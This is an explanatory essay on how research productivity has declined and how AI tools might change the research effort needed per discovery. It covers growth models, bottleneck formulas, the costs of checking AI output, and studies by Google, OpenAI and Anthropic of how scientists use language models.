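# How AI changes the research effort needed per scientific discovery

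## Research productivity and the number of researchers that progress needs

Research productivity is the amount of progress that one unit of research effort yields. Economists use it to study why technology in rich countries has advanced at a fairly steady pace over the past century while research effort has grown many times over. Chip makers and seed companies put far more research into each year's improvement than they did around 1970, but the improvements are no larger. If that pattern continues, steady progress will need more and more researchers.

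Artificial intelligence could change how much research effort a discovery takes. Language models (general-purpose AI systems that work with text and code, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) now draft papers, write software and prove theorems. Specialised models do single scientific tasks; AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Both kinds of system can reduce the effort needed, but they can also increase it, because people have to check the models' output and follow up false leads. Telling which effect is larger requires a measure of effort per discovery and some knowledge of how it changed before AI.

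### Growth, researchers and the ratio between them

The usual measure starts from an identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers

Growth is the yearly percentage increase in some measure of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the corn yield per acre. Research productivity is that growth divided by the number of researchers. By definition, then, growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers, and the difficulty is in choosing what to count. Effort per discovery is the inverse of research productivity, meaning the researcher time and other research costs needed for one unit of progress.

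The number of "effective researchers" is research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so it can differ from the headcount. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, the economist Clancy's review of the evidence for the OECD, gives an example. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs only 500 scientists, but the effective number is still 1,000 because the whole budget could have hired that many. Dividing by the wage keeps the count from rising merely because a richer country pays its scientists more.

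### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applied the identity to single technologies, firms and the US economy. It found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling in almost every case.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. This rate held for half a century. To count the researchers behind it, they collected the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, as recounted in the magazine Asterisk, while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

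Crops are in one respect a cleaner test than phones, because an ear of corn has changed much less as a product over the past fifty years. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, research effort on corn and soybean yields rose about sixfold if pesticide and fertiliser research counts, and more than twentyfold if only breeding and genetic engineering count. For long stretches, however, research effort on cotton and wheat held steady, and so did the growth of their yields.

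For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the number of clinical trials and journal articles about each disease with the years of life saved per 100,000 people. They used these counts because they could not easily assign spending to single diseases, since work on one illness often helps with another. The years saved per trial or article held steady or rose during some periods before 1990 but fell over the long run.

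Case studies may be unrepresentative, so the researchers also compared growth in sales, employment, market value and revenue per worker with research effort at each publicly traded US firm. These growth figures are crude measures of innovation (a firm can raise its sales by entering a new market with an old product), but for most firms growth per researcher dropped from one decade to the next. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis for China and Germany and found a decline in Germany about as large as the American one and a much steeper decline in China.

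Economists measure technology across the whole economy by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given mix of labour, capital and other inputs. US research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity has therefore fallen by about 5% a year.

Research productivity has also fallen in AI. What's New Under the Sun describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, who compared the number of authors publishing on machine learning with progress on standard tests, including 56 in computer vision. The number of researchers in that field had risen about tenfold, but progress had not visibly sped up.

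Research productivity has not fallen in every industry and country. A study by Miyagawa and Ishikawa, which the same essay covers, found that between 1996 and 2015 it fell in manufacturing in all five countries studied, but results in information services were mixed, with an improvement in Germany.

### From a yearly decline to a halving time

A fall of a few per cent a year is easy to underrate. The halving time, the number of years in which research productivity drops by half, makes it easier to grasp. If productivity falls at a steady rate r, it stands at e^(−rt) of its starting level after t years, and it reaches one half when

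t = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69 / r

For chips, r is the natural logarithm of 18, which is 2.89, divided by the 43 years from 1971 to 2014. That gives 6.7% a year and a halving time of about ten years. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same halving time. The same calculation for crops, with yield growth treated as constant, gives a range that depends on how broadly researchers are counted.

| Area | Period | Rise in effective researchers | Yearly fall in research productivity | Halving time |
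|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.7% | 10 years |
| Crop yields, broad count | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 4.5% | 15 years |
| Crop yields, narrow count | 1969–2009 | up to 24-fold | 7.9% | 9 years |
| US economy | since the 1930s | about 20-fold | about 5% | 14 years |

To keep growth steady, a country must double its research effort each time research productivity halves. At the economy-wide rate of decline, that is roughly every 14 years.

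Critics object that these measures are too narrow. Chip researchers also work on energy efficiency, which transistor counts don't capture, and plant breeders also work on resistance to pests and drought, which doesn't show up in yields in a good year. This surely makes the measured decline too steep, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because research would have had to shift toward other goals by an implausibly large amount. What's New Under the Sun calculates that for true productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at the measured goal would have had to fall by 83 to 95% for corn, and from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015 for chip density.

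Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticize Bloom and colleagues on different grounds. In Clancy's summary, they argue that progress comes mostly from new categories of technology, so diminishing returns within each old category prove little. For example, people replaced horses with cars instead of breeding faster horses. This objection is weaker against the medical figures, because years of life saved include the gains from antibiotics, chemotherapy, gene therapy and every other new kind of treatment, and each year saved has also come to need more research. Total factor productivity also captures new categories in principle, but it is a noisy measure and can slow for reasons unrelated to technology, such as consumers spending more of their income on services.

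### Why steady growth can need ever more researchers

Growth theory offers a compact way to describe the decline. In 1990 Paul Romer built a model in which ideas drive growth because many people can use the same idea at once. A firm that opens a second car factory has to buy new machines and hire new workers, but it can reuse the blueprints. In Romer's equation the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers, so that twice as many researchers bring twice the growth. The twentieth century did not go that way, and in 1995 Charles Jones proposed a version that fits it better. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, give both equations. With an exponent for crowding among researchers, Jones's version reads:

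growth of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

An equation of this kind, which gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas, is an idea production function. The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and its growth is the yearly percentage rise.
- S is the number of effective researchers.
- δ is a constant for how good researchers are at their work in general: their methods, tools and institutions.
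- λ describes crowding. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles growth. Below 1 it does less, because people duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- β describes how much harder progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. At β = 0 the equation is Romer's (if λ is 1). Above 0, each 1% rise in the stock of ideas lowers the growth that the same researchers can achieve by about β per cent.

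The number of researchers that steady progress needs follows in two steps. Suppose A grows at a constant rate g. The left side of the equation then never changes, so the right side cannot change either, and since δ is fixed, S^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant. A power of a quantity grows at the exponent times the quantity's own growth rate. S^λ therefore grows at λ times the growth rate of S, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times g. The two cancel only if

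growth rate of S = βg / λ

A fixed number of researchers can keep the growth rate constant indefinitely if β = 0, but the number must increase without limit for any positive β.

β is much lower for chips than for the whole economy. Chip density grew at 35% a year while the number of researchers working on it grew at 6.7%, which gives a β of about 0.19 if λ is 1. For an economy whose productivity grows at 1.5% a year, a 5% yearly fall in research productivity implies a β of about 3.3. A 1% improvement in chip density therefore makes the next one only slightly harder, far less so than a 1% improvement in the whole economy's productivity does. Research productivity still falls faster in chips because chip density grows so much faster than the economy's productivity.

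If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. Suppose λ = 1 and research productivity has been falling at 5% a year, which halves it every 14 years. With S fixed, growth would drop to half its old rate after 20 years and to a quarter after 60. Each halving takes longer than 14 years because slower growth means the stock of ideas rises more slowly, and so does the difficulty of finding new ones.

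The equation also implies that a one-off improvement in research tools raises growth only temporarily. Suppose a new instrument doubles δ once. Growth doubles at first, but the stock of ideas then rises faster, which makes new ideas harder to find, and growth falls back towards the rate that the increase in researchers can support. The level of technology ends up 2^(1/β) times what it would otherwise have been, or about 23% higher when β is 3.3. With a constant number of researchers, better tools alone could keep growth up only if δ kept doubling, about every 14 years at the economy-wide rate.

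In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population. Growth in the Jones model therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, and it falls towards zero if the population stops growing. This is why economists are interested in machines as another source of research effort.

One objection to treating a positive β as evidence that research is getting harder is that proportional growth can fall even when discoveries are no harder to make. What's New Under the Sun gives the example of cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10% a year when it holds ten recipes and by 1% when it holds a hundred, yet inventing a recipe has become no harder. Clancy makes the same point with corn, where an annual gain of 1.5 bushels an acre is 1.5% growth when the yield is 100 bushels and 1.0% when it is 150. In the equation, this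 is the case β = 1, where a fixed number of researchers adds a fixed amount each year.

A budget for a given number of effective researchers also buys computers and laboratory equipment, which improve as the economy grows. The standard models predict that this improvement is just large enough for a constant effective number of researchers to sustain constant percentage growth, even though each bundle of real resources yields only a constant number of ideas, but that prediction failed. Whether this means ideas are "harder to find" is partly a matter of definition, but anyone who wants computers or crops to keep improving at the same percentage rate has to fund a growing number of effective researchers.

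### The burden of knowledge

β gives the decline a size without giving it a cause. One candidate is what the economist Benjamin Jones, in a paper of 2009, called the burden of knowledge. A newcomer has to learn a good part of what a field already knows before adding to it, and the more the field knows, the longer that takes. Researchers can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or by specialising more narrowly, which means that a project needs more people to cover the same ground. Both raise the effort behind a discovery. Jones found the expected traces in data on inventors: as knowledge grew, people were older at their first invention and worked in larger teams. As Fort and colleagues note, he did not tie these changes to the growth of the whole economy in the data, so they support the mechanism without showing how much of the decline it explains.

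Some also blame institutions for falling research productivity: companies have withdrawn from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and universities reward citations over exploration. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that as research draws in a growing share of the workforce, it takes people who are less suited to it, and average output per researcher falls. They expect this kind of decline to end once the share stops rising. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a tool that shortens learning would ease the burden of knowledge but wouldn't fix a bad reward system.

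### Have ideas or growth become harder to find?

All the evidence so far measures ideas by their effects on yields, chips or output. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) objected that this merges two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth, and that the loss of productivity might occur in the second. They used patents as a direct count of ideas and linked them to US Census records of private firms. Their revised paper, released in May 2026, follows firms from 1977 to 2021 and covers 85 to 89% of domestic patents.

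The simplest of their tests divides the number of patents by inflation-adjusted research spending. This ratio rose to about 1.5 times its starting level between the late 1970s and 2012–2016. It fell among publicly traded firms alone, which helps explain why earlier researchers saw a decline. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% by the 2010s, and much of the newer patenting comes from firms that older datasets missed.

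A raw count could rise because firms patent trivial things, so Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, the top 5% of all US patents since 1836 ranked by how much their text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above where they began. Asterisk, writing about the 2025 version, reported a threefold rise since 1977. That figure calls for caution because the newer version shows a rise and fall.

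Within a given firm, a 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in 2012–2016. These are correlations, so something else may have driven both spending and patents, though its influence would have had to grow over the decades to produce the trend. Patenting that research spending does not explain showed a clear long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken over time. However, the part of firms' growth that their own patents do not account for fell, especially after 2002.

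Patents are an imperfect measure of progress. Many inventions are never patented, because firms keep them secret or cannot protect them, and patents differ enormously in value. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become scarcer. Asterisk reports another problem from the 2025 version of their paper, which found that the stock market's valuation of the average new patent had fallen.

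The two camps also calculate productivity differently. Patents per dollar is based on the absolute number of new ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. In the idea production function with λ = 1, new ideas per researcher equal δ · A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is below 1. If β is between 0 and 1, patents per dollar can therefore rise while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls. A rise in patents per dollar is not compatible with the β above 3 that the economy-wide figures imply, unless patents and economic productivity measure different things. They probably do, and this difference is central to the dispute.

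Neither side denies that growth now takes more research. In Fort and colleagues' own data, research spending roughly triples while growth in sales per worker stays flat. They attribute the loss to forces common to all firms, and suggest that firms may now learn less from each other's ideas. Asterisk attributes it to markets in which productive firms no longer win customers from weaker ones. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), the think tank where Goldschlag works, extends the argument to AI, reasoning that if a shortage of ideas never held growth back, a large supply of AI-generated ideas may raise growth less than the usual models predict.

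### Papers, validated results and growth

"Discovery" can mean a paper, a verified result, or a step in economic or technical growth, and the effort needed for one can rise while the effort needed for another falls.

Effort per paper is the easiest to measure and has hardly risen. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was very stable through the twentieth century and has edged up since. But the typical paper now seems to contribute less. Papers increasingly cite older work, and the variety of phrases in paper titles, a rough gauge of how many distinct ideas a field is pursuing, has declined since about 2005. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of science Nobel Prizes went to work published in the preceding 20 years, and the share is now closer to half.

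Effort per validated result is the total work, including checking and failed attempts, divided by the number of results that hold up, such as a proof that others have verified, a material that a laboratory has made and tested, or a drug that works in patients. Suppose a paper takes 100 days of work and half of all papers hold up. Each validated result then takes 200 days, plus the time to check two papers. If a new tool cuts the work to 50 days per paper but only a quarter of papers hold up, each validated result still takes 200 days, plus the time to check four papers. Effort per validated result has therefore risen, even though effort per paper has halved.

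Bloom and colleagues measured research effort per unit of growth. This ratio can rise even when each validated result takes less effort to produce, because it also depends on how much the results matter and whether anyone uses them.

All three measures of effort include the cost of computing. Suppose a group employs ten researchers at $150,000 a year each and spends another $1.5 million a year on computing. By the wage measure, that is 20 effective researchers. If the group lets five people go, spends their salaries on more computing and produces the same results, its output per person doubles, but it still counts as 20 effective researchers and its effort per discovery stays the same.

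## What happens when AI does only part of the research

AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a research project. An economist can have a language model write code and summarise the literature, but still has to choose a question, get access to the data and judge whether the result is believable. How much faster the whole project gets depends largely on how long these remaining tasks take.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model of this problem. (He is the Jones of the burden of knowledge; Charles Jones wrote the growth equation.) In the model, a laboratory or company has a fixed research budget and divides it between people and machines so as to make as much progress as possible. Three quantities decide how much AI helps:

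- The task share, s, is the part of the project's time or cost that goes to the tasks AI can do.
- AI's productivity, m, is how many times more of those tasks the same money or time now buys.
- The strength of bottlenecks depends on substitutability, σ, which is how far more of one task can make up for less of another. The lower σ is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

Because the budget is fixed, any change in the rate of progress is a change in research productivity.

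### When no task can replace another

The simplest case is a project that needs every task in a fixed amount, so that σ is zero. Let the project take one unit of time before AI. The tasks that AI can do take s of it and the others take 1 − s. If AI does its tasks m times as fast, they now take s/m, and the whole project takes 1 − s + s/m. Therefore

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/m)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do half of the work ten times as fast. That half then takes five days instead of 50, while the other half still takes 50. The whole project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast as before.

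Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when many processors share part of its work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who work with agents, with human judgement as the part that more agents cannot speed up.

The speed-up in this example stays below 2 however fast the AI becomes, because the other fifty days remain. A tool that is only ten times as fast but covers 60% of the work gives a speed-up of 2.2.

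### When tasks can partly replace each other

Most research is more flexible than this. A chemist who can simulate molecules cheaply may run more simulations and fewer laboratory tests. Jones's model allows for such shifts, and with s as the share of cost before the improvement, its general form is

gain = [(1 − s) + s · m^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this reduces to the first formula, and as σ approaches 1 it approaches m^s. Jones uses a different parameter, θ, where σ = 1/(1 − θ), so his main case of θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5. The table uses the earlier example, in which half of the cost is in tasks that AI does ten times as well.

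| Substitutability σ | Gain at m = 10 | Ceiling when m is unlimited | Share of the budget that AI's tasks take at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 24% |
| approaching 1 | 3.2 | none | 50% |

The gain rises with σ because researchers do more of the task that AI makes cheaper. At σ = 0.5, when a task becomes ten times cheaper, researchers do about 3.2 times as much of it relative to the other tasks. Its share of the budget still falls from a half to a quarter, so most of the money goes to the tasks that AI cannot do.

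For any σ below 1, the term with m vanishes as m grows without limit, which leaves a ceiling:

maximum gain = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

In the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Jones sums this up as "Bottlenecks kill infinities." His example uses the harmonic average, which small values dominate. If researchers become infinitely productive at half of their tasks and their productivity on the rest stays at 1, the harmonic average is 2. This is lower than the ceiling of 4 in the table because everyone in the talk's example stays at their old tasks. In the paper's model, the laboratory moves the money it has saved to the slow half, does twice as much of that work and doubles its progress again.

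### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. For small improvements, Jones's answer is the machines' share of research spending. If machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by 1% times that share. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries, so machines account for at most a third, and the extra progress is at most about 0.33%. The true figure is probably lower, since the other third also pays for buildings and materials. It also falls as the machines improve, because they then take a smaller share of the budget.

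Jones considers several cases of large improvements at σ = 0.5. In all of them, machines initially account for a third of spending, and they already do half of the tasks in the cases where that share affects the result.

| Change in AI | Rise in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity in half of what machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Unlimited productivity in everything machines already do | 2.25 times |
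| Machines take over all human tasks, at their present productivity | 2.25 times |
| Unlimited productivity, and machines take over 25% of human tasks | up to 4 times |
| Unlimited productivity, and machines take over 90% of human tasks | up to 225 times |

When AI's productivity is unlimited and σ = 0.5, the ceiling on acceleration is the square of one divided by the share of the original cost that AI leaves untouched. In the last row a fifteenth remains, so the ceiling is 15², or 225. In the second row two thirds remain, so it is 1.5², or 2.25. A tenfold acceleration is therefore out of reach, however capable AI is, until it takes over about half of the tasks that people do now. Beyond that point, the productivity AI needs for a tenfold acceleration falls quickly. A hundredfold improvement is roughly enough if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, and a tenfold improvement is roughly enough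 at 80%.

However, automating a larger share of research tasks does not by itself increase progress per dollar. If machines are only just cheap enough to be worth using, they could take over every remaining task without changing it.

The share also has to account for every cost of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI laboratories, where experiments need a lot of computing and a shortage of computing or data can hold up progress as easily as a shortage of people. It cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If AI made those researchers four times as productive, research output per dollar would rise only 1.3-fold at σ = 0 and 1.4-fold at σ = 0.5.

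All these multiples describe the initial effect of an improvement, which fades as it does with any one-off gain in research tools. With the economy-wide β of 3.3, a permanent 2.25-fold rise in research productivity eventually makes technology about 28% more advanced than it would otherwise be.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The value of σ affects the ceiling much more than it affects the gain at m = 10. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes 0.61 as a central value for AI research and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 plausible. If AI's tasks account for half of the cost, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0 and 59 at σ = 0.83, while the gain at m = 10 only rises from 1.8 to 2.8. Predictions about very good tools are therefore fairly safe, but predictions about superhuman AI depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well.

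Jones has one direct estimate of σ, from a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor examined how a team's results depend on its members' abilities in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found strong bottlenecks in every field, with a median σ close to 0.5. But the study varied the people in a team, and machines may combine with people differently. For AI research, estimates of how easily computing can replace researchers range from not at all to quite easily, and Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

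Jones also argues from history. Statistical software runs in seconds a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Data analysis is a large part of economists' work, yet economics has not visibly advanced ten times as fast since the software arrived. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by a similarly huge factor. These examples are suggestive, but they can't settle the value of σ. Nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, and research productivity was falling for other reasons over the same decades, so the software may have prevented a steeper decline.

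A better argument for low σ is that many projects cannot tolerate mistakes. A score of 98% is excellent on an exam, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty does not fly. Jones expects much research to be like the rocket, where one wrong step can make the whole project fail. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the task. Liang calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in only 37% of attempts, and at 95% per step it almost never does.

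### How a tool can make a project take longer

Because models make mistakes, somebody has to check their work. Let v be the checking cost, the time people spend verifying and correcting what AI produces, as a share of the original project. With tasks in fixed proportions,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/m + v)

Suppose AI can do 40 days of the work in a 100-day project four times as fast. Without checking, the project would take 60 + 10 = 70 days. If checking takes 35 days, the total is 105 days, 5% longer than without AI.

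The tool saves time only if the checking time v is less than s(1 − 1/m), which is 30 days here. Halving the checking time would help more than any increase in the AI's speed. If the model did its 40 days of work instantly, the project would still take 95 days, whereas halving the checking time would cut it to 87.5.

Checking can take that long even if the model was right. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), it may involve reading the original sources, examining assumptions, reproducing a result, asking another expert or running an experiment. The paper also gives a reason why v may not fall as models improve. Better models can help with the checking, but they also produce more material, with more connections between its parts, and take researchers into fields they know less well.

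Liang also counts the work of telling an agent what to do and splitting a project into pieces it can handle. In his model, total human effort grows in proportion to the size of the project unless the agent needs no help. His simulations count the effort of specifying one decision as one unit. When 30% of decisions are new to the agent, the user spends 0.84 units per decision with a weak agent and 0.36 with a strong one. When 80% are new, the user spends 1.99 units with the weak agent, so a researcher who could make each decision as quickly as explain it would do about twice as much work as without the agent. Liang chose these settings for illustration, so the results show how a tool could add to a researcher's work, but not how often that happens.

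Researchers can skip the checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that many will, because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result, and competition rewards those who don't wait. But this may only pass the work on to readers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader must reconstruct it to verify it. If an author saves three days by leaving a paper unchecked and ten readers each spend an extra half-day on it, the field loses a net two days.

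Three other effects can raise the effort per discovery:

- False leads use up laboratory time and materials before they fail.
- If many groups follow the same models' suggestions, they crowd into the same topics and duplicate one another's work.
- Editors, reviewers and funders have to screen more submissions to find the same number of good ones.

The time spent on a single project includes none of these, so a researcher can work faster while the field as a whole puts more effort into each discovery.

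### What if the tasks change?

The formulas describe a single improvement in a fixed list of tasks. Critics of the bottleneck argument reply that AI keeps spreading to new tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every four months. Using the lengths of 96 software and research tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. If people start with half of the work, they keep 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. Even with tasks in fixed proportions, the maximum speed-up then rises from 2 times to 5 times and then to 12.5 times.

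This is a serious objection to treating any particular ceiling as permanent. Yet the 60% is uncertain (Tadepalli's range for the underlying parameter gives 30% to 73%), and it comes from work on computers, so it is weak evidence about laboratory experiments. Raising the ceiling also doesn't guarantee reaching it. If the number of chips stays fixed and models become no more efficient, AI that takes over more tasks has less computing power for each one. In his simulations of AI research, slow gains in efficiency limit progress more than slow growth in the share of tasks AI does in 80% of cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has begun to track that share for AI research with a list of over sixty tasks.

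The remaining tasks, such as choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, may matter most. Anthropic concedes that its models are still much weaker at these tasks, but argues that most progress in AI comes from small, routine improvements, and that a researcher who only sets directions can steer far more work than before. By the first formula, if setting directions were 5% of the work, the ceiling would be a factor of 20. That holds only if setting a good direction for each project takes no longer when there are twenty times as many projects.

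Researchers can also reorganise their work around AI. Jones expects teams to shrink as models replace assistants and specialists in other fields. Smaller teams spend less time on coordination, a gain the formulas leave out, and would ease the burden of knowledge. But reorganisation can also create work for people. In her comments on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points to particle physics, where computers transformed central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools create new tasks.

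Another reply is that people will do more of the tasks AI speeds up instead of finishing the same project sooner. Liang connects this to Gustafson's law, the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's law in computing, under which people use more processors to run bigger problems. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of software error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of saved research effort would overstate the gain.

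In research, the cost of testing also limits the gain from doing more of a cheap task. Suppose a candidate material costs $1 to propose and $99 to test. If proposals become free and the laboratory tests every one, the same budget covers only 1% more candidates. *NOVA* (2026) concludes more generally that when verification costs much more than generation, the capacity to verify sets the rate of discovery. A laboratory can escape this limit if it tests only some of the candidates and a model ranks them well. A model that doubled the share of successful tests would nearly halve the cost of each success, even if it proposed no more candidates than before.

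AI may also take over the checking, which would lower v directly. Computer programs can test code and verify formal proofs with little human effort. For work without such tests, models can review each other. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, all of which the company's engineers had missed. That makes it a useful addition to human review, but it would have missed the rest. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code that Claude writes. Even with perfect automatic checks, researchers would still have to specify what they want, because a test can reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

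## How scientists use language models and what they say they gain

How much AI reduces the effort needed for a discovery depends on which tasks scientists give it and how long they spend checking the results. Three AI companies published data on both in autumn 2026. Google released a study with Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech in September, and Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs within a day of each other in November. Each company combined records of how scientists use its own models with a survey. No company counted discoveries, so the gains they report are estimates of time saved or of future output.

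In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) drew on about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models. To find the scientific ones, they removed private and educational use, kept only occupations in which research is common, and then applied a classifier based on the OECD's definition of research. They also catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models, with uses ranging from protein structure to weather forecasting, and surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK.

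OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. It compares seven fields: biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) has Benjamin Jones, who built the bottleneck model, among its lead authors. It covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, with 128,914 in Claude's general interfaces for conversation and office work and 78,135 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the sample includes only people on individual plans and excludes automatic calls from other software. The researchers also surveyed 528 scientists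 and used an economic model to estimate how far AI could raise research output.

### SciNet, a list of research tasks

To interpret session counts, Anthropic's team needed to know how much of a scientist's work each task makes up. They used SciNet, a dataset by Lukas Althoff, another of the lead authors, and Cristian Alamos. It divides science into 34 fields, 318 subfields, 7,262 tasks and 90,583 steps. It is modeled on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Althoff and Alamos had a language model write similar descriptions for research and checked them against thousands of papers and a collection of laboratory protocols. SciNet also includes an estimate of the hours a researcher spends on each task in a year. Because these hours are estimates rather than records from time diaries, any errors in them would affect the comparisons below between AI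 use and research time.

Two language-model classifiers sorted the sessions. One labeled whether a session was scientific research, and the other assigned it a field, a subfield and a task from SciNet. The researchers kept only these labels, so they never saw anyone's data or unpublished ideas.

To test the classifier, the team generated 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. The classifier got the field right in 83% of them, the subfield in 74% and the task in 69%. Half of the transcripts contained the label's wording, which made them easier to classify; in the other half, task accuracy was 64%. Roughly a third of the task labels were therefore wrong, and the share could be higher for real sessions, which are probably messier.

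The results for whole fields and broad groups of tasks are more reliable. Park reports that the main correlations moved by no more than 0.04 when the researchers kept only the sessions in which the classifier was most confident, about 60% of the total. This check can't detect mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence.

### Which tasks scientists give to AI

Anthropic's team grouped the tasks into eight categories and compared each category's share of sessions with its share of research time. Three categories account for over 70% of the research time.

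| Category | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Scientists use both products for drafting manuscripts more than for any other task. They use them much less for gathering data than its share of research time would suggest, mainly because so much of that work happens in clinics and laboratories. If AI did everything else instantly and people still gathered all the data by hand, research with tasks in fixed proportions would be only 3.5 times as fast.

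The surveyed scientists ranked generating ideas and gathering data as the activities that matter most for their results, but they make little use of Claude for either. Generating ideas and hypotheses takes up 7.1% of research time and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions. The main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use Claude where it already performs well and not on the problems they call hardest.

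To test this, the researchers ranked SciNet's tasks by how well AI could do them. A language model compared research steps in pairs and judged which step AI would handle better. These judgments produced ratings like those of chess players. Compared with their share of research time, tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, have about twice the share of Claude sessions and about four times the share of Claude Code sessions. Tasks in the bottom fifth, such as purifying a mixture, account for almost none of the sessions.

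The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), gives the correlations behind this ranking. A task's rating correlates at 0.78 with its suitability for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and at −0.57 with the amount of physical work it involves. The first correlation may explain what AI is good at, but language models supplied most of the study's key measures, so part of it may come from consistency among a model's own ratings.

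Use also varies between fields. Computer science has the largest share of ordinary Claude sessions, at 11.9%, followed by engineering and medicine. Relative to their numbers, mathematicians, statisticians and social scientists use Claude a lot, while chemists and medical researchers use it little. The differences are larger in Claude Code. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions there, and specialists in AI and machine learning are 1.2% but account for 15.2%. These researchers are the most likely to try a new AI tool early, so their heavy use doesn't prove that AI helps them more than it helps others.

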